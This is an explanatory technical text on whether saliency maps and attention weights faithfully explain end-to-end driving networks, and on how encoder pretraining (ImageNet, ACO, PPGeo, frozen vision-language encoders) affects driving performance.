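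Other versions of LRP pass down only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues prove that repeating such a step through many layers makes the result depend less and less on where the relevance started. Suppose each layer has two units, and each step sends 60% of a unit's relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. Starting with all the relevance on the left gives (1, 0), then (0.6, 0.4), (0.52, 0.48) and (0.504, 0.496). Starting on the right ends at (0.496, 0.504), so after three steps the two maps are almost the same. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the maps explaining "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same picture were practically identical. A steering map with this defect might look the same for left and right steering commands.

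### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks that need no knowledge of the correct saliency map. In the parameter-randomisation test, they replace a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compare the maps before and after. In the data-randomisation test, they shuffle the training images' labels and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If a map stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned.

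They ran these checks on image classifiers. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially when weights were randomised. Those from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Gradient × input maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The absolute values in these maps stayed similar to the originals, but when signs were included, the correlation dropped to zero almost immediately. In steering, the sign separates left from right, so showing only absolute values hides the part of the map that depended most on the learned weights.

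Adebayo and colleagues also explain why an untrained network can produce a convincing outline. In a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. Within an evenly coloured area, the pattern of active positions is the same around every pixel, so the gradients are equal. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

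"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" did not test VisualBackProp, but part of the result is predictable because the method computes its mask only from the activations of the convolutional layers. Randomising PilotNet's three fully connected layers would make the steering useless but leave the mask unchanged, so VisualBackProp would fail the first stage of the parameter test. Randomising the convolutional layers would change the activations, and the masks made during training suggest that the visible effect can be large. An experiment would be needed to show how much of a lane line would survive in the mask of a fully random network, or of one trained on shuffled steering angles.

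Later work has questioned how much these checks prove in general. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports an objection by Binder and colleagues that some similarity scores stay misleadingly high because the structure of the input survives the randomisation. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which concerns networks that label every pixel of a driving scene, points out that some layers of an oversized network contribute little to the output, so a map may rightly stay the same when they change. These objections don't explain away VisualBackProp's failure, because its mask by definition stays identical even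 when the layers that produce the steering command are randomised.

People can't be relied on to notice such failures in the maps. In a user study in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants rejected a classifier with a randomised top layer because its labels were wrong, and rarely because of its saliency maps. Similarly, if a car's steering layers failed, an engineer inside would notice from how the car steered, while the mask on the monitor would still show neat lane lines.

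### Saliency tests on recent driving models

Researchers still use saliency maps to check driving networks. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) compares maps to see whether mirroring the training images helps a steering network adapt to Australian highways. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds training objectives to two driving networks and measures how well their saliency maps overlap with boxes around hazards. If a map highlights 400 pixels and 80 of them fall inside a 100-pixel box, the map covers 80% of the box, but only 20% of the highlighted area is inside it.

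Such scores measure a map's plausibility, which is how well it matches what people think the network should use, rather than its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the network does use. A map can score well by highlighting a pedestrian who doesn't affect the planner's output, and a faithful map of a planner that relies on roadside trees would score badly. The modified training in *Interpretable Decision-Making* also improved one network's driving score by 10%, which is good evidence for the training method but doesn't validate the maps.

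A common faithfulness test for classifiers removes pixels in order of their saliency and records how fast the network's confidence falls. A steering network outputs 1/r rather than a confidence, so a tester would track the change in 1/r. If the saliency map is faithful, this change should be larger than when pixels are removed at random or in the order given by an edge detector. The gaps left by removed pixels remain a problem because the network was not trained on images with gaps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes a benchmark that retrains the network on images with the pixels already removed. Several saliency methods did little better than a random ranking on this benchmark.

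When a planner scores many candidate paths, the tester must also choose which number to explain. A region that lowers every path's score by the same amount can greatly change the winning score without changing the decision, so it is often better to explain the gap between the best path's score and the runner-up's. The same backward methods can also start from a single internal unit, such as one from the sparse autoencoders in *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026). In planners built on transformers, the tester can also read the attention weights, which the network already computes when choosing a path.

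## Do attention weights show what a driving network relies on?

An attention weight shows what share of a layer's input comes from one region, but not how much the driving depends on that region. In one planner, replacing the features with the highest weights moved the planned path by 0.7 metres on average. In an older steering network, researchers could black out more than half of the highlighted regions without noticeably worsening the steering.

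### A steering network with built-in attention

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, added an attention layer to a steering network. Five convolutional layers modelled on PilotNet's turn each camera image of 160 by 80 pixels into a grid of 20 by 10 locations, with 64 features for each location. The rest of the network is recurrent, meaning that it carries a memory, called the hidden state, from one frame to the next. For each frame, the network does the following:

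1. It gives every location a score, based on the location's features and the hidden state from the previous frame.
2. It turns the 200 scores into positive weights that sum to one, using the softmax function: weight of location i = exp(score of i) / Σ exp(score of j), where the sum runs over all locations j.
3. It multiplies each location's features by its weight.
4. It passes the weighted features to the recurrent layer and predicts 1/r, as PilotNet does.

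Earlier attention models added the weighted features of all locations together, leaving one set of 64 numbers. Kim and Canny kept the 200 sets separate, one for each location, because adding them tends to discard information about where things are. A lane line on the left and an identical one on the right would contribute the same features to the sum, although they require different steering.

Keeping the locations separate makes their weights harder to compare, because the next layer has its own parameters for each location and can compensate for a small attention weight. If it multiplies one location's features by 50 and another's by 1, an attention weight of 0.001 at the first contributes as much as a weight of 0.05 at the second. As in PilotNet, each location also summarises a wide patch of the image, so a bright spot over a guardrail may be due to something beside the rail.

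### The causal filter

Kim and Canny expected the heat maps to include irrelevant regions. An attention layer has to let through anything that might matter, because only later layers work out what it is. In places where road signs often stand, they argued, attention will also fall on trees and bushes. They therefore tested each highlighted region by removing it:

1. Enlarge the grid of weights to the size of the image and blur it.
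2. Draw 500 random points from this heat map, with more points where the weights are higher. Treat time as a third dimension, so that points from consecutive frames can belong together.
3. Group the points with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins densely packed points and sets isolated ones aside.
4. Draw a convex outline around each cluster, or "blob", and set all the pixels inside it to zero.
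5. Run the network on the altered image. Keep the blob if the steering error rises, and delete it from the heat map if not.

Suppose the steering is off by 1 degree in an image with a lane line and a bush. If blacking out the line raises the error to 3 degrees and blacking out the bush leaves it at 1, the filter keeps the line and deletes the bush.

Unlike NVIDIA's pixel-shift experiment, the filter tests the highlighted regions one at a time, so it can separate a lane line from a bush. But it can miss cues that duplicate each other. If the network can steer by either of two lane lines, the filter may delete both, because blacking out one still leaves the other.

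A more serious problem is that the filter keeps a region only if blacking it out increases the error, rather than if it changes the steering at all. Suppose a billboard makes the network steer 2 degrees too far left. Blacking it out corrects the steering, so the error falls and the filter deletes the billboard from the map. The filter can therefore hide harmful cues, which are the ones an engineer most needs to find. It can also keep irrelevant blobs, because the network may react to the black polygon itself. Kim and Canny don't say how much the error had to rise.

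### Accuracy and the share of spurious blobs

Kim and Canny used over 1.2 million video frames, about 16 hours of driving in California, mostly on highways in clear daytime weather. The data came from the company Comma.ai, the Hyundai Center of Excellence at Berkeley (HCE) and Udacity. The table gives the mean absolute error in steering angle on test data. The ranges in the attention column cover three settings of λ, which controls how strongly training encourages attention to spread across the image.

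| Data set | Driving | PilotNet-style network | Recurrent, no attention | Recurrent, with attention | Spurious blobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 7 hours, highway and urban | 2.54° | 2.58° | 2.44–2.56° | 62% |
| HCE | 1 hour, highway | 1.27° | 1.57° | 1.18–1.25° | 58% |
| Udacity | 8 hours, urban | 4.12° | 4.15° | 4.15–4.19° | not reported |

Attention therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all. The differences between the networks are small compared with the spread of the individual errors, so the table doesn't show that attention improved the steering either.

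By the filter's test, about six in ten blobs were spurious, so anyone who took the unfiltered heat map as an explanation would be wrong about most of the highlighted regions. Kim and Canny observed attention on lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead, and concluded that the network relies on features that human drivers use. They supported this with example images but did not count how many of the surviving blobs covered each kind of object. The evidence that many highlighted regions don't matter is therefore stronger than the evidence about which kinds of object the network relies on.

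A "spurious" blob is one whose removal did not worsen the steering in that scene. Giving weight to its location can still be useful, because a roadside bush may not affect the steering but a stop sign in the same place would.

### Cross-attention in planners

Planners built on transformers compute attention weights by comparing queries with keys. A query is a list of numbers that may represent a candidate path or one future moment of a path. Each image region has a key, which the planner compares with the query, and a value, which contains the information to pass on. Learned weight matrices produce all three. When the queries come from the path and the keys and values from the images, the operation is called cross-attention:

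output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of components in each query and key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two match. If the components are independent and have a variance of 1, these dot products have a standard deviation of √d. Dividing by √d keeps them in a similar range whatever d is. Without this, a large d would often give almost all the weight to a single region.

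Suppose d is 4 and a query's dot products with the keys of the road, a parked van and a tree are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now suppose that later layers use only one component of the values, which is 1 for the van and 0 for the road and the tree. The output for this component is 0.24, all of it from the van, even though the road has the largest weight.

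### VLG-Drive's attention and the replacement test

In *VLG-Drive*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that takes its image features from two pretrained networks, both kept fixed while the planner trains. One is a vision-language model, which processes images together with text, and the other recovers the scene's three-dimensional structure. VLG-Drive divides the images from its front-left, front and front-right cameras into 1,530 cells and merges the two networks' features for each cell. Eight queries, one for each half-second of a four-second path, then collect information from these cells and 54 other tokens. The training targets came from recorded car motion and the fixed networks' outputs, so nobody labelled which cells should receive attention.

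To analyse attention, Zhang and colleagues picked twelve scenes, three for each of the route commands left, right, straight and unknown. They projected the reference path into the camera images and marked the cells on and directly around it. This tube made up 2.19% of the dense cells but received 12.89% of the attention, about six times an even share. The remaining 87% of the attention went elsewhere.

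Attention to each camera also varied with the route command. In the left-command scenes, the front-left camera received 36.9% of the attention on the dense cells and the front-right camera 23.6%. In the right-command scenes, the shares were 15.1% and 32.8%. With a straight command, the front camera received 59.5%, and with an unknown command the attention was nearly even. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the planner uses the same features differently depending on the manoeuvre. However, they compared different scenes, and the road usually looks different before a left turn and a right turn. To isolate the command's effect, they would have needed to change the command while keeping the images fixed.

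To test whether the planner relies on the cells with high attention, Zhang and colleagues replaced the features of selected cells with the average feature from the same camera, in every layer of the planner, then recalculated the path.

| Replaced cells | Average shift of the path points |
|---|---|
| 5% with the most attention | 0.717 m |
| Random cells, same number | 0.066 m |
| 5% with the least attention | 0.0009 m |
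| Tube around the reference path | 0.414 m |
| Random cells, same number as in the tube | 0.043 m |

Replacing the most attended cells moved the path about eleven times as far as replacing random ones. This is good evidence that these cells, as a group, matter to the plan in the twelve scenes. The tiny effect of the least attended cells is less informative, because it largely follows from the architecture. The image features reach the path only through cross-attention. Let w be the attention weight of a cell, v its value and m the value that replaces it. If the weights stay the same, the layer's output changes by

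w × (m − v)

When w is almost zero, the change is almost zero whatever the cell contains, although in the actual test the keys change too, so the weights can shift. A large w doesn't guarantee a large effect, because v may be close to m or the difference may have little effect on later layers. In this planner, low attention is therefore better evidence that a cell doesn't matter than high attention is that it does.

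The tube result avoids some of this circularity because Zhang and colleagues chose the tube's cells by position rather than attention weight. But the random cells are a weak comparison, since they are scattered over the whole image and some may lie in the sky or on buildings. Replacing a strip of road beside the tube would have shown whether the planner depends on the path itself or on the road surface in general.

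The test also doesn't show which objects matter. The vision-language model mixes information from different parts of the images, and its text prompt contains the route command and the car's recent motion. The features of a cell on the road ahead may therefore include information about a pedestrian elsewhere or about the car's own movement, and replacing the cell removes that information too. Kim and Canny had considered masking features instead of pixels. Masking features takes less computation, but they thought it too coarse to separate objects such as cars and lane markings.

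The average shift doesn't distinguish between directions. A sideways shift of 0.7 metres could take the car close to the edge of its lane, while the same shift along the path over four seconds would mean only a small change in speed.

### How attention pictures are made

In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) visualise the attention weights of DriveSTA, a planner that generates 64 candidate paths, refines them and picks the one with the best predicted score. They warn that the weights describe "feature access, rather than the causal importance of individual image regions".

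The way Rao and colleagues made their pictures supports this warning. Each refinement picture averages 9,216 sets of weights, one for each combination of 12 refinement steps, 12 layers, 8 attention heads (parallel sets of attention weights within a layer) and 8 path points. As with VisualBackProp's masks, averaging can hide a single strong response, such as one head attending to a pedestrian. Each picture also has its own colour scale, so it has a bright region even if the weights are nearly equal. The pictures leave out the tokens for the car's recent motion, so they can't show whether these received more attention than the road. Rao and colleagues also chose scenes with readable attention patterns, so the pictures don't show how common such patterns are.

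Rao and colleagues also ran an intervention, but on all the video features at once. They set these features to zero in the part of DriveSTA that scores candidate paths, and left the paths themselves unchanged. This lowered the selected paths' scores on a 100-point driving benchmark by 3.2 points when the candidates were refined, and by 4.4 points when they were unrefined. The scoring therefore relies on the video, but this test can't confirm that it relies on the bright regions in the pictures.

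### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument over what attention weights explain began in language processing. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the attention weights of recurrent networks that process text often correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of a word's importance. They also constructed very different weights for the same text that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two conflicting heat maps fit the same prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

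Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this depends on what an explanation is. If it is one plausible account of a decision, another plausible account doesn't refute it. If it is an account of how the network actually reached the decision, the test has to include the whole network. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for individual texts without changing the layers that normally compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different attention. They then gave the attention weights to a simpler model as a fixed guide, and the deliberately different weights helped it less than the original ones. They concluded only that attention might still be useful as an explanation.

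The dispute also applies to the driving networks that Kim and Canny trained with three settings of λ. Higher settings spread the attention over more of the image, but the steering error on the Comma.ai data barely changed (2.52, 2.56 and 2.44 degrees). Following Jain and Wallace, one could argue that such different maps can't all explain equally good steering. One could reply, following Wiegreffe and Pinter, that the maps come from three separately trained networks, which may really use different regions. Blacking out the same region for each network and comparing the changes in steering would test whether they do.

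Masking tests like this can show whether a particular network's output depends on a particular region in the scenes tested. They leave open whether attention is an explanation in general, because that depends partly on how "explanation" is defined and because the result for one planner may not hold for another.

### Removing objects from a planner's input

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, compared attention with the effects of removing objects in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They used PlanT 2.0, a transformer that plans from a map, a route and a list of objects instead of camera images. This makes removal much cleaner, since deleting a car from the list leaves no black patch behind. They removed each object in turn and calculated

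relevance = max(change in planned speed / 2.0 m/s, average shift of planned path / 1.5 m)

An object counted as relevant if its relevance score was above 1. If removing the car ahead changes the planned speed by 3 m/s and the path by 0.3 metres, the car's score is the larger of 1.5 and 0.2, so it counts as relevant. The divisors used to calculate the score allow for the fact that PlanT's plan changes somewhat when the same objects are listed in a different order. In 99% of such cases, the changes were smaller than the divisors.

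Lusvarghi and Gozalvez predicted which objects were relevant by ranking them by attention score and keeping those before the first sharp drop. With scores of 0.40, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.04, the drop comes after the second object, so the first two count as relevant. They combined PlanT's attention weights into scores in three ways: using only the last layer, adding up all layers and heads, and multiplying the layers' weights together to follow information through the network.

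None of these methods found all the relevant objects. When smaller drops were accepted, the methods found more of them but also added many irrelevant ones. The last layer's weights gave the worst results throughout. One likely reason is that PlanT's earlier layers exchange information between objects, so by the last layer the token for one car may also contain information about another. Attention worked well on straight roads with one lane in each direction and less well on multi-lane roads and at intersections.

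Some of the apparent mistakes may come from the strict definition of relevance. An object that changes the planned speed by 1.5 m/s counts as irrelevant, although a passenger might well notice the difference. Removing one object at a time also has the same weakness as blacking out one blob at a time. If two pedestrians are on a crossing, the car may still stop when either one is removed, so both seem irrelevant.

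Earlier work on PlanT reached a more favourable conclusion about attention weights, but it tested whether they pick out dangerous objects, not whether PlanT's own plan depends on those objects. The work gave a rule-based driving program only the object to which PlanT paid the most attention and checked how well the program avoided collisions.

Even a perfect removal test can't show whether a network should rely on an object. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines removal with a separate estimate of whether an object could physically affect the car, based on its position, motion and type. The method was tested on SparseDrive, a planner trained on recorded human driving. On average, objects that could affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as objects that could not. But in individual frames, the most influential object that could not affect the car changed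 the plan as much as one that could.

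## How do driving features differ from those of an image classifier?

An image classifier should give a dog the same label wherever it appears in the picture, but a steering network must change its output when the edge of the road moves, so features that suit one task may not suit the other. In one simulator study, a driving network that used a classifier's features without adjusting them failed on more than 90% of routes. But the same features were a good starting point when training could adjust them, and several planners from 2026 drive well on general-purpose image features that were not adapted to driving.

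### Invariance and equivariance

Let f be a network or one of its layers, and let S be an operation that shifts an image sideways. If the output of f stays the same when the image shifts, f is invariant to the shift. If the output shifts along with the image, f is equivariant:

invariance: f(S(image)) = f(image)

equivariance: f(S(image)) = S(f(image))

A convolutional layer that moves its filter one pixel at a time applies the same filter everywhere, so it is equivariant, apart from effects at the borders. When the input shifts, its output shifts by the same amount. A classifier as a whole should be invariant, meaning that its output stays the same when the input shifts. A steering network fits neither definition exactly. Its output is a single number, which can't shift sideways, but it needs to be position-sensitive, so that the number changes by an amount that depends on the size of the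 shift.

In the six-pixel row (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), dark grass (0) meets a bright road (1). A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives the feature map (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). If the edge moves two pixels to the right, the row becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) and the map becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0).

A classifier can check whether there is an edge by taking the maximum of the map, which is 1 in both cases, or the average, which is 0.2 in both. A steering network can multiply the value at each position by its own weight, for example (−0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.02), and add up the products. This gives −0.01 for the first row, a gentle left turn, and +0.01 for the second, a gentle right turn.

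### Pooling and strided convolution

Pooling layers make a network partly invariant to where a feature appears. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window, so a window of two gives 1 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0). Many classifiers also end with global average pooling, which replaces each of the last feature maps with its average over all positions.

PilotNet has no pooling layers. It shrinks its feature maps with strided convolutions, and its first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position in the last maps. A strided filter can preserve information about position that max-pooling discards. For example, a filter with weights of 1 and 2 gives 2 for (0, 1) and 1 for (1, 0), while max-pooling gives 1 for both. Three of PilotNet's convolutions have a stride of two, so moving the image by eight pixels moves the last feature maps by one cell. A smaller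 movement changes the values in the cells, and the later layers can use those changes to determine position more precisely.

A network with global average pooling can still steer. In *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2022) trained 21 architectures to steer, including a plain convolutional network that averages its last feature maps in this way. They used about five hours of recordings from a full-size car and tested each network in a simulator built from such recordings. When they tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each architecture, all of them drove about equally well in conditions like those in the training data.

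Perspective may explain how features averaged across an image can still encode the car's position on the road. Suppose a camera looks straight ahead from 1.5 metres above a flat road. A road edge 1.5 metres to the left appears as a line tilted 45 degrees from the vertical, because tan(tilt) = sideways distance / camera height. If the car drifts until the edge is only 0.5 metres away, the tilt falls to about 18 degrees. Filters for different tilts would respond differently to the two lines, and averaging over image positions preserves that difference. A small change in the car's heading is harder to recover, because it mostly shifts the image sideways and leaves the tilts unchanged.

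Pooling therefore makes some information about position harder to recover, but networks can learn to compensate. Lechner and colleagues trained all their networks on the same steering task, so their results concern architecture and don't show whether features learned from classification would have worked. A follow-up, *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2024), found that network size mattered more than architecture when conditions differed from those in the training data.

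### What each task can discard

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs commonly used to train classifiers, has separate labels for more than a hundred breeds of dog. A classifier trained on it needs features for fur, ears and muzzles, but it can ignore whether the dog is on the left or the right. A driving network should slow down or steer around any dog in the lane, so the dog's breed and coat texture are irrelevant, but half a metre of sideways position may decide whether the car has to react. Some texture does matter for driving, since it can help separate asphalt from grass.

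An object's size in the image is also a poor guide to its importance. A traffic light may cover only a few pixels and still determine whether the car stops, while a building that fills a third of the image is usually irrelevant.

These differences follow from the tasks, but a network may keep information it doesn't need. NVIDIA's pixel-shift experiment showed that PilotNet's steering changes in proportion to the movement of the salient regions, but it did not include a classifier to compare how the two use position. A fairly easy way to test whether driving networks discard a dog's breed would be to freeze a trained driving network, feed its features to a small classifier, and see how well that classifier learns to name breeds. The driving studies discussed below did not run this test, so the loss of such detail is only inferred from the task.

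### Classifier weights as a starting point

Researchers have compared the two kinds of features mostly by pretraining. They train an image encoder (the layers that turn an image into features) on one task, copy its weights into a driving network, and then train that network on driving data. The encoder is fine-tuned if this last step changes its weights, and frozen if the step changes only the layers after the encoder.

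In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) started their driving network, CILRS, from ImageNet weights. Its encoder is a 34-layer ResNet, much deeper than PilotNet, and it outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. The team hoped that pretraining would provide generally useful features and make the results depend less on the random starting weights. Results still varied noticeably between training runs, which suggested that the order of the training images matters too.

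Later experiments with CILRS show that starting from ImageNet weights does help. *Learning to Drive by Watching YouTube Videos* (Zhang, Peng and Zhou, 2022) trained the network on up to 40,000 examples from one town in the CARLA simulator and tested it in another town with different weather. With all 40,000 examples, it completed 81.3% of the routes when initialised with random weights and 90.7% when initialised with ImageNet weights. With 4,000 examples, the figures were 0% and 21.3%.

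### ACO: grouping images by steering

Zhang and colleagues wanted to find out whether an encoder pretrained for driving would do better still. Their method, ACO, works as follows:

1. Train a model on a small labelled data set to estimate a car's steering from optical flow, which is the apparent motion of the pixels between two frames.
2. Use this model to label 1.3 million frames from 134 YouTube driving videos with estimated steering.
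3. Train the encoder to give similar features to frames with similar steering, even if one shows Amsterdam at dawn and the other Madrid at night.
4. At the same time, train it to give similar features to two altered copies of the same frame and different features to different frames. This second objective comes from an existing method called MoCo, which uses no steering labels.

The table gives the share of routes completed in the new town. "Driving videos" means the YouTube videos.

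| Encoder's starting weights | Fine-tuned, 4,000 examples | Fine-tuned, 40,000 examples | Frozen, 40,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0% | 81.3% | 4.0% |
| ImageNet | 21.3% | 90.7% | 6.7% |
| MoCo, driving videos | 19.3% | 80.7% | 54.7% |
| ACO, driving videos | 30.7% | 96.0% | 61.3% |

The last column shows the largest measured difference between classifier and driving features. With a frozen encoder, ImageNet features were hardly better than random ones, while ACO's were good enough for most routes. Pooling can't explain the difference, since all four encoders have the same architecture.

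Steering labels can't explain most of the gap between ImageNet and ACO either. MoCo used none and still reached 54.7%, only 6.6 points below ACO. Most of the gap must therefore come from other differences, such as pretraining on road scenes instead of photographs of objects. Behaviour cloning also exaggerates weaknesses in the features because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the recorded drives contained no recoveries from mistakes. When they trained the driving layers by reinforcement learning, in which the car learns from its own attempts, freezing the encoder hurt performance less.

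The ranking of the fine-tuned networks is also less certain than it appears in the table. Zhang and colleagues added a layer after the encoder that rescales its features. Without this layer, ACO's success rate with 40,000 examples fell from 96% to 78%, below the 90.7% for ImageNet weights.

Another baseline was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Pretrained on the same YouTube videos, it led to a success rate of only 46% after fine-tuning, much lower than with random weights. Its reconstructions kept the sky and buildings but oversimplified the lane lines and road edges. This fits the objective, because large areas contribute most to the reconstruction error. Training on road scenes is therefore not enough to produce useful driving features, since the training task also determines what the encoder keeps.

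Classifier features can still be useful for lane detection, however. When Zhang and colleagues used the encoders as starting points for three lane-detection methods, ImageNet weights gave the best results with all three. ImageNet scored 70.9, 74.1 and 76.1 on F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of lanes found, while the best scores for ACO were 70.4, 71.8 and 75.0. ImageNet weights may lead to good lane detectors after fine-tuning but still be a poor basis for steering when frozen.

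*Learning to Drive by Watching YouTube Videos* also tests the effect of leaving out random cropping and mirroring during training. MoCo normally includes these alterations, which teach the encoder to ignore where things are and which way round they face, but mirroring turns a left-hand bend into a right-hand one. Leaving them out raised ACO's success rate from 36% to 66% with 8,000 examples, and from 89.3% to 96% with 40,000.

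For MoCo, leaving them out lowered the success rate from 60.3% to 47.3% with 8,000 examples but made no clear difference with 40,000. So learning invariance doesn't always make an encoder worse for driving. ACO may have done worse with them simply because a mirrored frame has the wrong steering label if it keeps the old one.

*Action-Based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) also found that pretraining on drivers' actions helped, mainly in unfamiliar places. A contrastive method, which like MoCo learns by comparing images, completed 84% of the routes in regular traffic in the training town but only 49% in a new town. Encoders pretrained to predict actions did clearly better there.

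### PPGeo and its heat maps

ACO's training labels covered steering but not braking. *Policy Pre-training for Autonomous Driving via Self-supervised Geometric Modeling* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes PPGeo, a method that learns from the car's whole motion and needs no labels.

In the first stage, two networks receive neighbouring frames of a video. One estimates the distance to everything in the picture and the other estimates how the camera moved. To check these estimates, the training program uses them to rebuild one frame from the pixels of another and compares the result with the real frame. In the second stage, the encoder receives only one frame and has to predict the motion up to the next. If the car is waiting at a red light, the first stage can detect that it isn't moving because the frames barely differ. The encoder can't compare frames, so it has to rely on something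 in the single image, such as the red light or a stationary car ahead.

Wu and colleagues compared the pretrained encoders using Eigen-CAM heat maps, which highlight where the activation pattern that accounts for the most variation across the last feature maps is strong. In their examples, the maps for the PPGeo encoder mostly highlighted the lane ahead, or the vehicle in front or the traffic light when the car had to brake. The maps for the ImageNet encoder tended to highlight whatever object stood out, which was sometimes the vehicle in front and sometimes something irrelevant.

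This is the most direct visual comparison of the two kinds of features, but it consists of five example scenes judged by eye. Like VisualBackProp, Eigen-CAM uses only activations, not the steering output. The maps also show the encoders before fine-tuning, and an ImageNet encoder may highlight different things after it has learned to drive.

The driving scores are stronger evidence. The first two result columns below give the share of routes that CILRS completed in a new town after fine-tuning on 40,000 examples. The last column gives a different network's driving score on longer routes. This score combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions.

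| Encoder's starting weights | No other traffic | Other traffic | Driving score, longer routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.3% | 32.0% | 33.5 |
| ImageNet | 87.3% | 72.7% | 41.3 |
| MoCo | 69.3% | 66.7% | 32.1 |
| ACO | 92.0% | 47.3% | 33.1 |
| PPGeo | 96.7% | 84.0% | 47.4 |

PPGeo did best in every test, although its lead over ImageNet on the longer routes was about as large as the spread between its own runs. ImageNet came second in both tests with more demanding traffic, well ahead of ACO. Wu and colleagues attribute ACO's weakness there to its pretraining on steering alone, since responding to other traffic also requires throttle and brake. On the benchmark's measure of red-light violations, ACO scored 0.73, ImageNet 0.29 and PPGeo 0.04.

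It therefore makes little sense to speak of a single set of "driving features". An encoder trained to group scenes by steering can do well on empty roads but be a worse starting point for driving in traffic than an image classifier, which has learned to pick out objects. Work on pretraining with unlabelled driving videos continues. *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift* (Strong, Chang and colleagues, 2026), for example, aims to capture both the geometry of a scene and what objects it contains.

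### Driving on a frozen general-purpose encoder

Frozen ImageNet features gave a poor result in 2022, but *FROST-Drive* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that encoders taken from large vision-language models do not need to be adapted for driving. Such an encoder has learned from a very wide range of images and text, and fine-tuning it on a much smaller driving data set could damage what it has learned.

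They tested this on 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds each from the company Waymo, chosen to include rare situations such as construction work and fallen pedestrians. Their main measure, the rater feedback score, compares a predicted path with a reference path that has a score of 10. Let Δ be the error divided by the permitted error, taking the sideways or lengthways direction, whichever gives the larger value. Then

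score = 10 if Δ ≤ 1, and 10 × 0.1^(Δ − 1) otherwise

At 11 m/s or more, the permitted sideways error after three seconds is 1 metre. A path 1.5 metres off to the side therefore scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2.

The table compares encoders from a plain vision transformer and from vision-language models of different sizes, measured by the number of parameters in the whole model. The encoders from the two smaller models have 300 million parameters each, as many as the plain transformer.

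| Encoder | During driving training | Score | Average error over 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ImageNet | Frozen | 7.39 | 3.08 m |
| Plain | Fine-tuned | 7.79 | 2.15 m |
| Vision-language, 1 billion | Frozen | 8.09 | 2.42 m |
| Vision-language, 14 billion | Frozen | 8.17 | 1.88 m |
| Vision-language, 14 billion | Fine-tuned | 8.13 | 2.19 m |
| Vision-language, 78 billion | Frozen | 8.24 | 1.74 m |

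For the 14-billion model, freezing gave a clearly smaller distance error than fine-tuning but almost the same score. This supports the idea that a good encoder doesn't need fine-tuning, but is weak evidence that fine-tuning does much harm. The plain encoder improved on both measures with fine-tuning, as expected from the 2022 results. Dong and colleagues did not train an encoder from random weights, so we can't tell from their comparison how much pretraining contributed.

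The tests were also open-loop, so small differences in the results are weak evidence about actual driving. In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with similar prediction errors and found that one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of its trials. All the planners in the FROST-Drive comparison also received the car's motion over the previous four seconds, which can help to predict the path regardless of what the encoder provides.

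Freezing the encoder works better in FROST-Drive than it did in CILRS, perhaps partly because the encoder outputs 256 sets of features for each camera image, which can preserve where things are. A trainable layer then selects from them using cross-attention. The encoder can therefore represent the lane edge in general terms, and later layers can determine what its position means for the path.

*The Constant Eye* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Its planners use a frozen DINOv3 encoder, which learned from images without human labels and outputs a grid of features. Training adjusts only the planning layers and a small adapter, which includes a convolutional network that combines neighbouring positions in the grid. *S2Planner* (2026), which also builds on DINOv3, notes that the encoder learned from 1.7 billion images and separates different kinds of things well. This could help a planner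 recognise lane markings, signs and pedestrians in varied conditions.

A frozen encoder can't learn to discard information about a dog's breed or to respond more strongly to lane edges. Only the adapter and the planner can learn to select the features that matter for driving. A heat map of the encoder's activations would look the same before and after the planner learned to drive, so it wouldn't show what the planner had learned.

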